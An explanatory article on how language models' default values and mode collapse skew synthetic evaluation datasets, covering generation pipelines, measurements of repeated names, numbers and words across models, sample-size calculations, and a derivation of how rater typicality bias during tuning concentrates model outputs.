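# Language models' default values and mode collapse as hidden biases in synthetic evaluation datasets

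## How a generator's favourite values enter a test

A synthetic evaluation dataset is a set of test items that a language model has written, wholly or partly, and that developers use to measure other models. The items may be exam questions, patient records, customer messages or whole conversations. Developers use these datasets because having people write test items is slow and somewhat expensive, and because many behaviours have no existing test. The model that writes the items is called the generator.

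When a prompt leaves a name, an age or a city open, a generator tends to fill the gap with the same few answers. The answer it supplies most often is its default value. A dataset of a thousand items can therefore hold far fewer than a thousand distinct situations. If the tested models behave differently in the missing situations, the score poorly predicts how they will behave in general. Researchers call this a problem of evaluation validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it.

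### From a specification to a score

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2023) was the first large demonstration of the method. Earlier dataset builders had paid crowdworkers, reused existing text or filled in templates. Perez, Ringer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, instead had a model write 154 datasets on behaviours ranging from agreeableness to a stated desire for power.

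For most of the datasets, the specification was a single phrase, such as "subscribes to Christianity". The researchers put it in a prompt requesting statements that such a person would agree with and others would not, then changed the wording to get statements the person would reject. They drew 5,000 samples for each label. A second model, trained on human ratings to score replies, estimated how likely each statement's label was to be correct, and the researchers kept at most the top 500 statements per label. They then wrapped each statement in a fixed yes-or-no question and put it to the tested models. A model's score was the share of its answers that matched the behaviour.

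Newer tools automate more of this. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, released a pipeline that starts from a "seed", a configuration file with a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts and the choice of models. Four stages follow:

- Understanding: a model expands the description into a fuller account of what the researcher wants to measure.
- Ideation: a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a setting.
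- Rollout: a model plays the user, and any software tools, in a conversation with the tested model.
- Judgment: a model scores each transcript, and a further model reports on the whole suite.

The researchers used Bloom to build tests of four behaviours and run them on 16 models in a few days. Because the pipeline writes new scenarios on every run, they advise publishing the seed with any Bloom score. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer implementation, includes the same advice. Such tools are in regular use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), for example, mentions recent work by the UK AI Security Institute with Petri, a related tool that also relies on model-generated scenarios.

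In the persona datasets of Perez and colleagues, the generator wrote one sentence per item. In Bloom, the generator supplies the user, the setting and half the conversation, so its default values can enter the test in many more places.

### How a language model picks a value

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one and adds it to the text. Ansari (2026) points out in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that, for a fixed prompt with no earlier conversation, the model therefore defines exactly one probability distribution over answers. Running the prompt again gives another draw from the same distribution.

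Temperature controls how concentrated the draws are on the most likely tokens. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives London 90 percent, Manchester 9 percent and Leeds 1 percent, each as a single token. At a temperature of 2, the shares become about 70, 22 and 7 percent; at 0.5, London's share is 99 percent. London remains the most likely answer at every temperature, and high temperatures also produce garbled text. Perez and colleagues compared five temperatures from 0.8 to 1.6 and chose 1.4 as the best balance between variety and quality.

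A generator's training also affects how strongly it favours certain values. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually use an instruction-tuned model as the generator, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions. Ansari compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models on requests for a random whole number, and in every pair the tuned version spread its probability less evenly. In one extreme case, when asked for a number from 1 to 30, the tuned version of Google's small model gemma-3-4b put practically all of its probability on 17.

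In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers where many would be equally good. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that returned 42 in 78 percent of 200 calls for a random integer from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52 percent of calls. Parikh (2026) found the same pattern with words in *The One-Word Census*, where 105 models asked to pick any word answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

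Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, use the similar term "model collapse" for the gradual loss of skills in models that train on their own outputs over several generations. Mode collapse, by contrast, can occur without retraining, even in the first dataset a new model writes.

How the developer collects the values also matters. With independent requests, each value comes from a fresh call, so earlier values can't influence it. With batch generation, the model writes many values in one response, and earlier values influence later ones. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models both ways, having them draw 1,000 values from each of 15 standard probability distributions. In batches, the median model passed a statistical test of fit on 7 percent of the distributions. With independent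 requests, ten of the 11 models passed on none.

### Details the designer fixed, asked to vary, or never mentioned

One prompt from Perez and colleagues shows where a generator's defaults enter a test. They wanted to test sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat a user's opinion back to the user, and needed imaginary users. They asked the generator for a first-person biography of someone "politically liberal" or "politically conservative", including the person's name, home and interests. They fixed the political view but left the generator to choose the name and home, and they did not mention age or sex.

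The paper prints a few random results. Two of the conservatives are John Smith, 65, from Texas, and Ted Smith, 68, from Dallas, both men who golf and watch Fox News. The liberal user is Jane Doe, 45, from San Francisco, and a second Jane Doe appears in a different test as a language researcher from New York City. A handful of samples cannot establish how often these names occur in the full set, but they do show that a generator can add unrequested details to a requested one. If a tested model answers John Smith and Jane Doe differently, the cause could be politics, age, sex or region. Perez and colleagues noticed the stereotypes themselves.

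The size of that dataset is also misleading. The researchers generated 300 biographies for each political side and prepended each one to 17 questions, so the 10,200 items describe only 600 imaginary people.

Explicitly asking a model for variety does not guarantee it. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each and to place the correct answer randomly and evenly among A, B, C and D. The models still strongly favoured certain positions. A designer who asks for an even distribution does at least know to count how often the correct answer falls in each position.

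There is no such reminder for an unmentioned detail. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) requested 250 British patients without specifying demographics, and one model returned nobody under 25 and only nine distinct full names. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks by leaving some out of the prompt and checking whether the outputs still met them. Models often guessed the missing requirement, but inconsistently, and the guesses were more likely to get worse when the model version changed. But putting all the requirements into one prompt lowered performance, because the models followed long instructions less well.

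Because each generator has its own defaults, changing the generator can change the test even when the specification stays the same. Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 questions for a test of political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote requests for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. Grok 4's questions leaned towards the Democrats far more often than the others' did, Kimi K2's leaned conservative more often, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. All four models spread their questions fairly evenly across topics, so a developer who checked only the topics would have missed these differences.

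### What the dataset ought to contain

A dataset is skewed when the frequencies of its values differ from the target distribution, which is how often each value should appear given what the test is meant to measure. No single target suits every test, so it has to be chosen for each one.

Some developers want scores that predict performance on real cases, so they copy real frequencies. *MedAgentBench* (2025), a test of AI agents that work with medical records, draws its 100 patients at random from people who had a hospital sodium test on one particular morning. Their average age is 58, which is a poor match for the general population but a reasonable one for the hospital patients such an agent would deal with.

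Equal coverage makes more sense when no category deserves extra weight, as with the four positions of a correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Where failures are rare but grave, a developer may deliberately over-represent the dangerous categories. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a mental-health safety test, clinicians set 30 of the 100 simulated users at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. No real population has this mix, but a realistic sample of 100 would contain too few high-risk users to learn much about how a chatbot treats them.

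One dataset can mix these aims. Zhao and colleagues, for example, requested descriptions of people in coats, with sex and ethnicity in US census proportions and seven coat colours in equal shares. Designers also have to decide how to combine traits. VERA-MH assigned its simulated users' other characteristics at random and independently of one another, which is unrealistic but keeps traits from being linked as they were in the John Smith biography. It also left names out of the simulated users' instructions to avoid biasing their behaviour.

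Total variation distance measures how far a dataset lies from its target. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of category *i* in the dataset and *q*ᵢ is its share in the target. The result runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Take an invented test of a banking assistant in which the generator has made most of the customers middle-aged:

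| Customer's age | Generated dataset | Target: real customers | Target: equal coverage | Target: stress on older customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 5% | 30% | 33.3% | 20% |
| 35 to 64 | 85% | 40% | 33.3% | 20% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 30% | 33.3% | 60% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The dataset's shares differ from those of the real customers by 25, 45 and 20 percentage points. Half the sum of these differences is 45 points, or 0.45, which means that 45 percent of the items would have to change category for the dataset to match the real customers. The gap is larger if the developer wanted equal coverage, and larger still if the purpose was to stress-test the assistant with older customers.

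Ansari used this measure with an even spread as the target. For gemma-3-4b and the numbers 1 to 30, the distance was 0.135 in the base version and 0.966 in the tuned one, out of a maximum of about 0.967. The measure depends on the choice of categories. In the banking example, it would not show that every customer between 35 and 64 was exactly 42.

### Why checking the items one by one does not help

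Perez and colleagues had crowdworkers read at least 100 examples from each of 133 datasets and judge whether each one was relevant, correctly labelled and unambiguous. Average relevance was 4.4 out of 5, and the workers agreed with 95.5 percent of the labels. These ratings don't measure repetition, because each applies to a single example. Forty biographies of Jane Doe from San Francisco would all pass if each was acceptable on its own. Some workers did notice repetition after reading many examples in a row, and one complained that many "felt like barely changed or reworded examples of others".

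Filtering can also reduce diversity. Perez and colleagues found that their filter sometimes did so by favouring prototypical examples. It ranked each statement separately by confidence in the label, and the highest-ranked statements are often the most typical. Items that meet the guidelines can still differ from human-written ones. According to *SHELF* (2026), Gill and colleagues rewrote two reading-comprehension tests with a model and found the new items valid but easier for models than the originals.

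Evaluators have to check the whole set in a separate step, using a measure that can detect the skew in question. Zhang and colleagues list validity, fidelity and diversity as distinct dimensions of data quality, and a set can rate well on diversity and still be skewed. Bloom's diversity score for the suite rose and fell with the diversity that the researchers had configured. But when they compared political questions across generators, the political lean varied a great deal, while ratings for qualities such as realism hardly changed.

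*Patient-Zero* (2025), a system that generates synthetic patient records, was evaluated with both kinds of check. Four senior physicians judged individual records without knowing which ones a model had written. The researchers also compared the frequencies of nine features, including age group and smoking, with their targets. They used chi-square tests, which measure whether counts differ from expectation by more than chance would explain, and found no significant mismatch. Only the frequency comparison could have caught an excess of 42-year-olds, but it could still have missed a cohort in which all the smokers were men, because it tested each feature separately.

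## Measuring which values a generator prefers

A developer can find a generator's default values before using it to write test items. The developer first lists the details that the prompt leaves open, such as each customer's name, age, city and account balance in a test of a banking assistant. Reading about twenty trial items can reveal more details to list, because generators add some that nobody planned. The developer then sends the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh call, records the value generated for each detail, and compares the counts with the target distribution.

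### A count of first names

In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith measured which first names models prefer by sending 37,500 requests for a randomly chosen name to five Claude models from Anthropic's 4.5 and 4.6 generations. About half the requests were for a man's name and half for a woman's. Across several versions of the prompt, Marcus made up 23.6 percent of the men's names. With the plainest version, Claude Opus 4.5 returned Marcus in all 100 calls.

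The number of distinct names is a poor guide to variety here. The models produced 1,680 different names, but many of them were very rare. A better summary starts from Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a set of answers is:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that went to name *i*. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of names, the number of equally common names that would be just as hard to predict. Smith's full collection had an entropy of 7.1 bits, or an effective number of about 137. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 214 different names in 7,500 calls, but its effective number was only 22. Small samples limit this measure, since 100 calls can return at most 100 names.

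The wording of the prompt changed the defaults. In half of the trials, Smith asked for a name from any culture in history and told the model to imagine all such names as a "flat, uniform distribution". This more than doubled the number of distinct names across the five models, but Sonnet 4.5 became more predictable, and its entropy fell from 3.9 to 3.1 bits. When that prompt asked for a woman's name with no other text added, Sonnet 4.5 returned Amara all 105 times. A developer who measures defaults with one prompt and builds the dataset with another may therefore correct for the wrong names.

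The order of the options can also affect which one a model picks. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models picked "up" most often. When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the models tended to pick "left" and "right".

Settings also need checking, because a service may ignore them. Parikh reran a survey of 105 models at a temperature of 0, which should make a model give its most likely answer every time. For 47 of the models, the answers varied as much as before, so the service was evidently ignoring the setting. The safest measurement uses the same model version, provider, prompt and settings that will be used to generate the dataset. If the provider reveals token probabilities, a developer can also compute the distribution of a short answer directly,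 as Ansari did for numbers.

### Why a batch can correct itself and a fresh call cannot

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models and found that independent requests and batch generation give very different results. The batch prompt told the model to act as a random number generator and write exactly 1,000 samples from a named distribution. The prompt for independent requests asked for exactly one number.

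The simplest of the 15 target distributions were an even spread between 0 and 1, the bell curve, and a yes-or-no outcome with a 70 percent chance of yes. The hardest group included the Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. A set of numbers passed if a statistical test found no mismatch with the target, at a threshold where a truly random sample from the target would fail about 1 percent of the time.

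The median batch pass rate of 7 percent equals one distribution out of 15. GPT-4o did best, passing on six, including the three simplest. With independent requests, the only pass in the main results was Llama 4 Scout's on the yes-or-no outcome. When the researchers varied the temperature for two models, GPT-4o also passed on the Cauchy distribution at the highest setting, but every other independent run still failed. Changing the test's threshold did not change the independent results.

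A test on 1,000 values can reject a model for a fairly small error, so the size of the errors matters too. The researchers measured it with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values would have to move to match the target. For the even spread between 0 and 1, GPT-4o was off by 0.02 when it generated the values in a batch and by 0.16 when it generated them in independent requests. A model that answered 0.5 every time would be off by 0.25. On the yes-or-no outcome, five models had an error of 0.32 with independent requests, about what a model would get by answering yes every time.

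The difference comes from the model's input. In fresh calls, the input is only the prompt, so if the chance of 42 is 78 percent on the first call, it is still 78 percent on the thousandth. Making more calls gives a more precise estimate of the skew but doesn't reduce it. In a batch, the model predicts each number from the prompt and the numbers before it, so the probability of another 42 can fall after several 42s.

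*B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers to the same question in 30 fresh calls with its answers when asked 30 times in a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. When GPT-4o had to choose at random among four options, its favourite answer averaged 77 percent of the fresh calls but only 29 percent of the single conversation, close to the ideal 25 percent. When the question asked for a preference, the favourite's share fell only from 89 to 68 percent. Each answer's score is its share of the fresh calls minus its share of the single conversation, so a high score marks an answer that the model gives much less often once it can see its earlier answers.

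A test-writing prompt for "a typical customer" is probably closer to a question about preference than to a request for a random choice, so generating customers in a batch may correct the model's bias less.

Batches also have faults that counting how often each value appears can miss. Gu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write long lists of random digits and found sequences that repeated every ten values. In such a list, each digit can appear equally often even though the list is easy to predict. The models often wrote the wrong number of values, and the first values of each batch were skewed across repeated runs. A developer who requests many short batches would collect many of these skewed values.

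Very long batches have a different problem, a late rise in error that Zhao and colleagues call drift. They varied the batch length from 50 to 2,000 values for two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. Accuracy improved at first as the models corrected themselves, but the error rose steadily beyond 1,000 values.

A batch can also have the right mix of values for each attribute but combine them incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues also asked three models for pairs of related numbers. In batches, all three models passed the test on the second number taken alone, but none reproduced the distribution it should have when the first number was positive. A synthetic evaluation dataset with the same flaw could have the right mix of ages and the right mix of incomes but assign the wrong incomes to older people.

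### Skewed answers and skewed people

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the same failures appear in realistic material. In the first test, six models wrote medical questions and had to spread the correct answers evenly over four positions. Each question came from a separate call, so a model had no record of where it had placed earlier answers and could only have produced an even spread by choosing a position at random in each call.

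| Generator | A | B | C | D | Total variation distance from even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 46.8% | 35.1% | 5.5% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2% | 32.9% | 42.9% | 7.0% | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.9% | 28.2% | 36.8% | 18.1% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.8% | 35.6% | 31.5% | 11.1% | 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.6% | 42.3% | 22.7% | 6.4% | 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5% | 27.7% | 54.6% | 13.2% | 0.32 |

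Chance alone would give a distance of about 0.02 with 1,000 questions, so even DeepSeek's result is far from random. On the questions by GPT-OSS-120B, a model could score 54.6 percent without any medical knowledge by always answering C. Some of these generators are now old, but Gu and colleagues found a strong lean towards C in newer Gemini models as well.

In the second test, each model wrote 1,000 descriptions of people in coats, and the prompt set a target for height as well as for sex, ethnicity and colour. All six models missed all four targets:

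- **Sex:** the target was 49.5 percent men. GPT-4o produced 75 percent men and Llama 4 Scout produced 2.8 percent.
- **Ethnicity:** GPT-4o described no Hispanic people at all, against a target of 20 percent, and its share of Asian people was 33.5 percent instead of 6.5.
- **Height:** the average was only a few centimetres too high. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, should have been 10 centimetres but ranged from about 1 to 6, so very short and very tall people were largely missing.
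- **Coat colour:** seven colours should have appeared equally often. Llama 3.3 put 96 percent of its people in green.

The prompt included a sample description, of a Hispanic woman in a blue coat, which may have influenced the results. The researchers also reran the test on five of the models with one trait at a time. Only one of the 20 runs matched its target, DeepSeek's on sex, and several defaults changed:

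| Generator | Men, all traits together | Men, sex alone | Top colour, all traits together | Top colour, colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.7% | 3.1% | green, 96% | green, 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.4% | 51.9% | green, 28% | blue, 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3% | 2.3% | red, 39% | blue, 54% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.8% | 0.0% | green, 55% | green, 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 0.2% | red, 54% | green, 66% |

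GPT-OSS-120B favours green when asked about coat colours in isolation, but red when it writes a dataset. Developers can measure a generator's preferences more reliably by having it write complete trial items and taking the values from those.

### Answers that most models share

Defaults sometimes differ between models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared five more model families on random whole numbers from 1 to 100, and their most common answers were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. In many everyday categories, though, nearly all models have the same default.

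Parikh measured this agreement with 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", that each required a one-word reply. Each of the 105 models answered most prompts eight times, each time in a fresh call. Parikh counted two answers as the same only if the words matched exactly, after minor tidying such as merging plurals with singulars. This avoids having to judge whether longer texts are similar.

Oak made up 95 percent of the trees, and hammer 95 percent of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 percent of the total, and in the median category the top answer accounted for 58 percent. Some categories were more varied, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23 percent. When the request was simply to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity", and only 122 different words appeared in total. Dividing the writing among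 several generators should therefore add little variety in details like these.

The one-word limit does not explain the agreement, because oak still led with 95 percent when Parikh removed the limit. The limit did affect some names. Models limited to one word mostly named Picasso as a painter, while the free replies most often began with Vincent van Gogh.

To compare individual models, Parikh gave each answer a surprisal score, which shows how unusual it is among the answers of all the other models:

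surprisal = −log₂ [(count + 1) / (*N* + *V*)]

The count is how often the other models gave that answer, *N* is their total number of answers, and *V* is the number of different answers in the category. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. If the other models gave 832 answers covering ten kinds of tree, including 790 oaks and three birches, oak would score about 0.1 bits and birch about 7.7. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means its answers are half as likely among the other models. The scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's small model Phi-4.

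A model can score high while giving the same unusual answer every time. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76, higher than Claude Sonnet 5's 1.19, but it named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight calls. Parikh therefore also reports the number of distinct answers as a percentage of calls. For Opus 4.5 it was 15 percent, barely above the 12.5 percent that a model would get by repeating one answer eight times. Phi-4 reached 62 percent, though some of its rare answers were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

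Models also tended to give more typical answers when they reasoned before answering. This was true of 22 of the 25 models for which Parikh could turn reasoning off. The average score was 1.54 bits with the usual settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning. A developer who turns reasoning on to improve test items should measure the model's defaults again.

Models that avoided the most common answer mostly chose the same second one. Mustard made up 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95 percent of the inventors other than Edison. Banning a default value may do little more than make the second choice the new default, as when a model told not to pick 42 picked 37 instead.

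Word frequency has some influence on which answers models give, but it does not account for how dominant the top answers are. Parikh compared the models' answers with word frequencies from several large collections of text. More frequent words got somewhat more answers in most categories, but the top answer was the most frequent word among the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers, while "carrot" made up 92 percent. Across categories, the top answers averaged 63 percent, compared with the 12 percent expected if models had picked from the same answers in proportion to word frequency.

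People have favourites too, so some concentration is normal. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with published norms that record the first example people gave, and the models were more concentrated in 18. The top answer made up an average of 69 percent of the models' responses, against 36 percent of people's. Oak accounted for 95 percent of responses among the models and 31 percent among people. The models also rarely gave some common human answers, such as orange, which was the first fruit named by 14 percent of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

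One of the two exceptions was countries, where 66 percent of people named their own, the United States. The human figures come from American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, so the comparison is rough. Answers from a broader group would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap.

### Repetition in longer text

Exact matching works for names and colours but not for whole questions or stories, which can repeat an idea in different words. Researchers often compare the embeddings of longer texts instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

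Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Artificial Hivemind*, collecting 50 responses per model to each open-ended request from real users. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses. For each request, the researchers pooled 1,250 responses from 25 models, and the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. In their best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time, and the responses appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

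*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a similarity of 0.8 is a meaningful threshold. The original study compared its results with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead took pairs from the original responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8.

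This criticism does not account for the whole effect, because pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But neither study has a human baseline, so it is unclear how much of the remaining similarity is specific to models, especially since the river is a very old human metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

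The critics also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Of 2,150 responses from 43 models in the original study, 90.2 percent used a river and 3.3 percent used weaving. The supposed second cluster was tiny, but the river default was even stronger than the similarity scores had suggested. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tried on newer models, so the results for time are a poor guide to the other topics.

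For a dataset of longer items, labelled counts are more useful than an average similarity because they show which values are too common. A developer can have a model extract the setting, the problem and the type of person from each item, check a sample of these labels by hand, and compare the counts for the whole dataset with a target distribution.

### How many calls are enough

Weaker defaults take more calls to detect. Suppose a dataset should use 50 names equally often, each 2 percent of the time. Some names will repeat by chance, but the probability that any name appears three or more times in ten calls is only about 4 percent, so three appearances are good evidence of a default. The table gives the threshold that keeps the risk of a false alarm below 5 percent in larger samples, along with the chance of catching defaults of different strengths.

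| Calls | Repeats that signal a default | Chance of catching a 50% default | 20% default | 10% default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 32% | 7% |
| 30 | 5 | over 99% | 74% | 18% |
| 100 | 8 | over 99% | over 99% | 79% |

Ten calls would have exposed Opus 4.5's preference for Marcus. For most details, 100 calls are a reasonable start.

Small departures from a large target share take many more. If a value should have share *q* but really has share *p*, the number of calls needed for a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, using a standard test at the 5 percent level, is roughly:

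*n* ≈ [(1.96√(*q*(1 − *q*)) + 1.28√(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − *q*)]²

For answer positions, *q* is 25 percent. Detecting GPT-OSS-120B's 54.6 percent share at C would take about 26 calls, and detecting DeepSeek's 36.8 percent would take about 155. Detecting a position with a true share of 30 percent would take about 825.

Interpreting a missing value also requires a large sample. If a value never appears in *n* calls, its true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. GPT-4o produced no Hispanic people in 1,000 descriptions, which implies a share below about 0.3 percent. With only eight calls, the exact limit is 31 percent, so an absent value could still be fairly common. Parikh's eight calls per model therefore work well for the pooled results but give little information about any one model's rarer answers.

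These calls are cheap when the answers are short. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) collected about 326,000 single-token answers from 165 models for under $35, or about one cent per 100 calls. Complete trial items cost more because they are longer, but each one supplies a value for every detail on the developer's list.

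## Why instruction-tuned models settle on a few values

Repeated calls show which values a generator returns most often, but not why. The model itself may put most of its probability on a few answers, or the sampling program may be discarding the others. The distinction matters because a developer can change the sampling settings but usually can't retrain the model. Ansari distinguished the two causes by computing each model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples.

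### Computing the probability of every number

Ansari asked 18 lines of open-weight models for a random whole number from 1 to *N*, with *N* between 5 and 100. For each possible answer, the method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that spell the number, and then multiplies by the probability that the model stops there:

P(*n*) = Σ P(first token) × P(next token | first token) × … × P(stop | all tokens of *n*)

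The sum covers different spellings of the same number. Ansari scored two spellings, one with a leading space and one without, because most models treat them as different tokens.

Without the stop probability, the figures for different numbers would overlap. Suppose an invented model writes one digit at a time, begins its answer with a 1 in 60 percent of cases, and follows that 1 with a 7 in 90 percent of those. The answer 1 would then get 60 percent and 17 would get 54 percent, which add up to more than 100 because the 60 percent includes every answer of 17. If the model stops right after the 1 only 5 percent of the time, and always stops after 17, the true figures are 3 percent for 1 and 54 percent for 17.

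Ansari then divided each result by the total for all valid numbers, and left out models that gave a valid number less than 10 percent of the time. The calculation for 1 to 100 takes at most 200 short runs of the model and has no sampling error. In a check on one small model, the top answer had a computed probability of 57.9 percent and made up 58.7 percent of the valid answers in 5,000 samples. The method misses unusual spellings. It also needs access to token probabilities, so Ansari could apply it only to open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters.

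### What changes after tuning

To compare base and tuned models fairly, Ansari gave the base models two worked examples and began the tuned models' replies with "Answer: ", so that both had to supply a number next. For numbers from 1 to 30, the tuned model's answers were further from an even spread than the base model's in all 15 pairs, with a median increase in distance of 0.48. The distance increased least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in gemma-3-4b, from 0.135 to 0.966.

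Tuning also changed which kinds of number the models gave. The table shows medians for the range 1 to 100, where a median of 1 means no preference. The first two rows compare the endpoints with the average number between them.

| Numbers from 1 to 100 | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest number, 1 | 0.36 | under 0.001 |
| The highest number, 100 | 0.41 | under 0.001 |
| Multiples of ten, without 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
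| Other multiples of five | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Odd numbers compared with even ones | 1.16 | 2.09 |

Base models already gave the endpoints less often than other numbers, and tuned models almost never gave them. Only the tuned models avoided round numbers. Some of these habits resemble how people choose numbers, and Ansari suggests that the models may pick up human habits from the tuning data, which the developers have not published. If generators choose ages or payments the same way, a dataset will lack the boundary cases that testers often care about most, such as a customer at the minimum age for an account.

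Tuning did not lead the models to the same top answer. For numbers from 1 to 100, the most common top answer was 42, but it ranked first in only 13 of 33 tests of tuned models. For numbers from 1 to 30, the probability of 17 rose with tuning in ten pairs and fell in five.

The sampler contributed little to this concentration. Many services use top-p truncation, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 95 percent. At a temperature of 1, truncation added a median of 0.035 to the distance from an even spread, and never more than 0.082. The effect was larger in one case at a temperature of 0.7, where truncation raised the share of a small model's top answer from 58 to 80 percent. A developer who turns truncation off will recover some rare values, but most of the concentration will remain.

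### How a mild human preference becomes a strong default

Mode collapse was first attributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In this method, people compare replies, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. A writer known as Janus blamed RLHF in a 2022 post, *Mysteries of Mode Collapse*, but soon added a correction, because the main model in the post, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, had probably been trained with a different method. Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, later found that RLHF does reduce the variety of a model's outputs, although it also helps models handle unfamiliar inputs.

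*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this loss of variety to the people who compare replies for training. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they may favour the more typical of two equally good replies. The paper calls this typicality bias and shows mathematically how training can amplify it.

For a single prompt, let *b*(*y*) be the base model's probability of answer *y*, and *u*(*y*) the answer's real quality. Since a base model learns to predict ordinary text, log *b*(*y*) is a reasonable measure of how typical an answer is. The reward is then:

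*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α log *b*(*y*)

Here α is the strength of the typicality bias. Training looks for new probabilities *p*(*y*) that give a high average reward without moving too far from the base model:

maximise Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *b*(*y*)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models have identical probabilities and grows as they separate. The number β sets how heavily training penalises that separation, and training of this kind is called KL-regularised. To find the best *p*, define a candidate distribution *g*, in which *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

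*g*(*y*) = *b*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

With a little algebra, the quantity to maximise becomes:

β log *Z* − β Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *g*(*y*)]

The first term does not depend on *p*. The second is another KL divergence with a minus sign, so it is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when *p* equals *g*. The best possible tuned model is therefore *g* itself. Substituting the biased reward turns exp(α log *b*(*y*)/β) into *b*(*y*) raised to the power α/β, which gives:

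*p*(*y*) ∝ *b*(*y*)^γ × exp(*u*(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels out. What remains is the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ, and any positive bias makes γ greater than 1. Suppose a base model places a British customer in one of three cities, and all three would suit the test equally well:

| City | Base model, or tuning without bias | α = 0.5, β = 0.25 (γ = 3) | α = 0.5, β = 0.1 (γ = 6) |
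|---|---|---|---|
| London | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Manchester | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| Leeds | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |

The two biased columns have the same rater bias and differ only in the penalty for diverging from the base model. Leeds's share of customers has fallen from one in 20 to one in 250.

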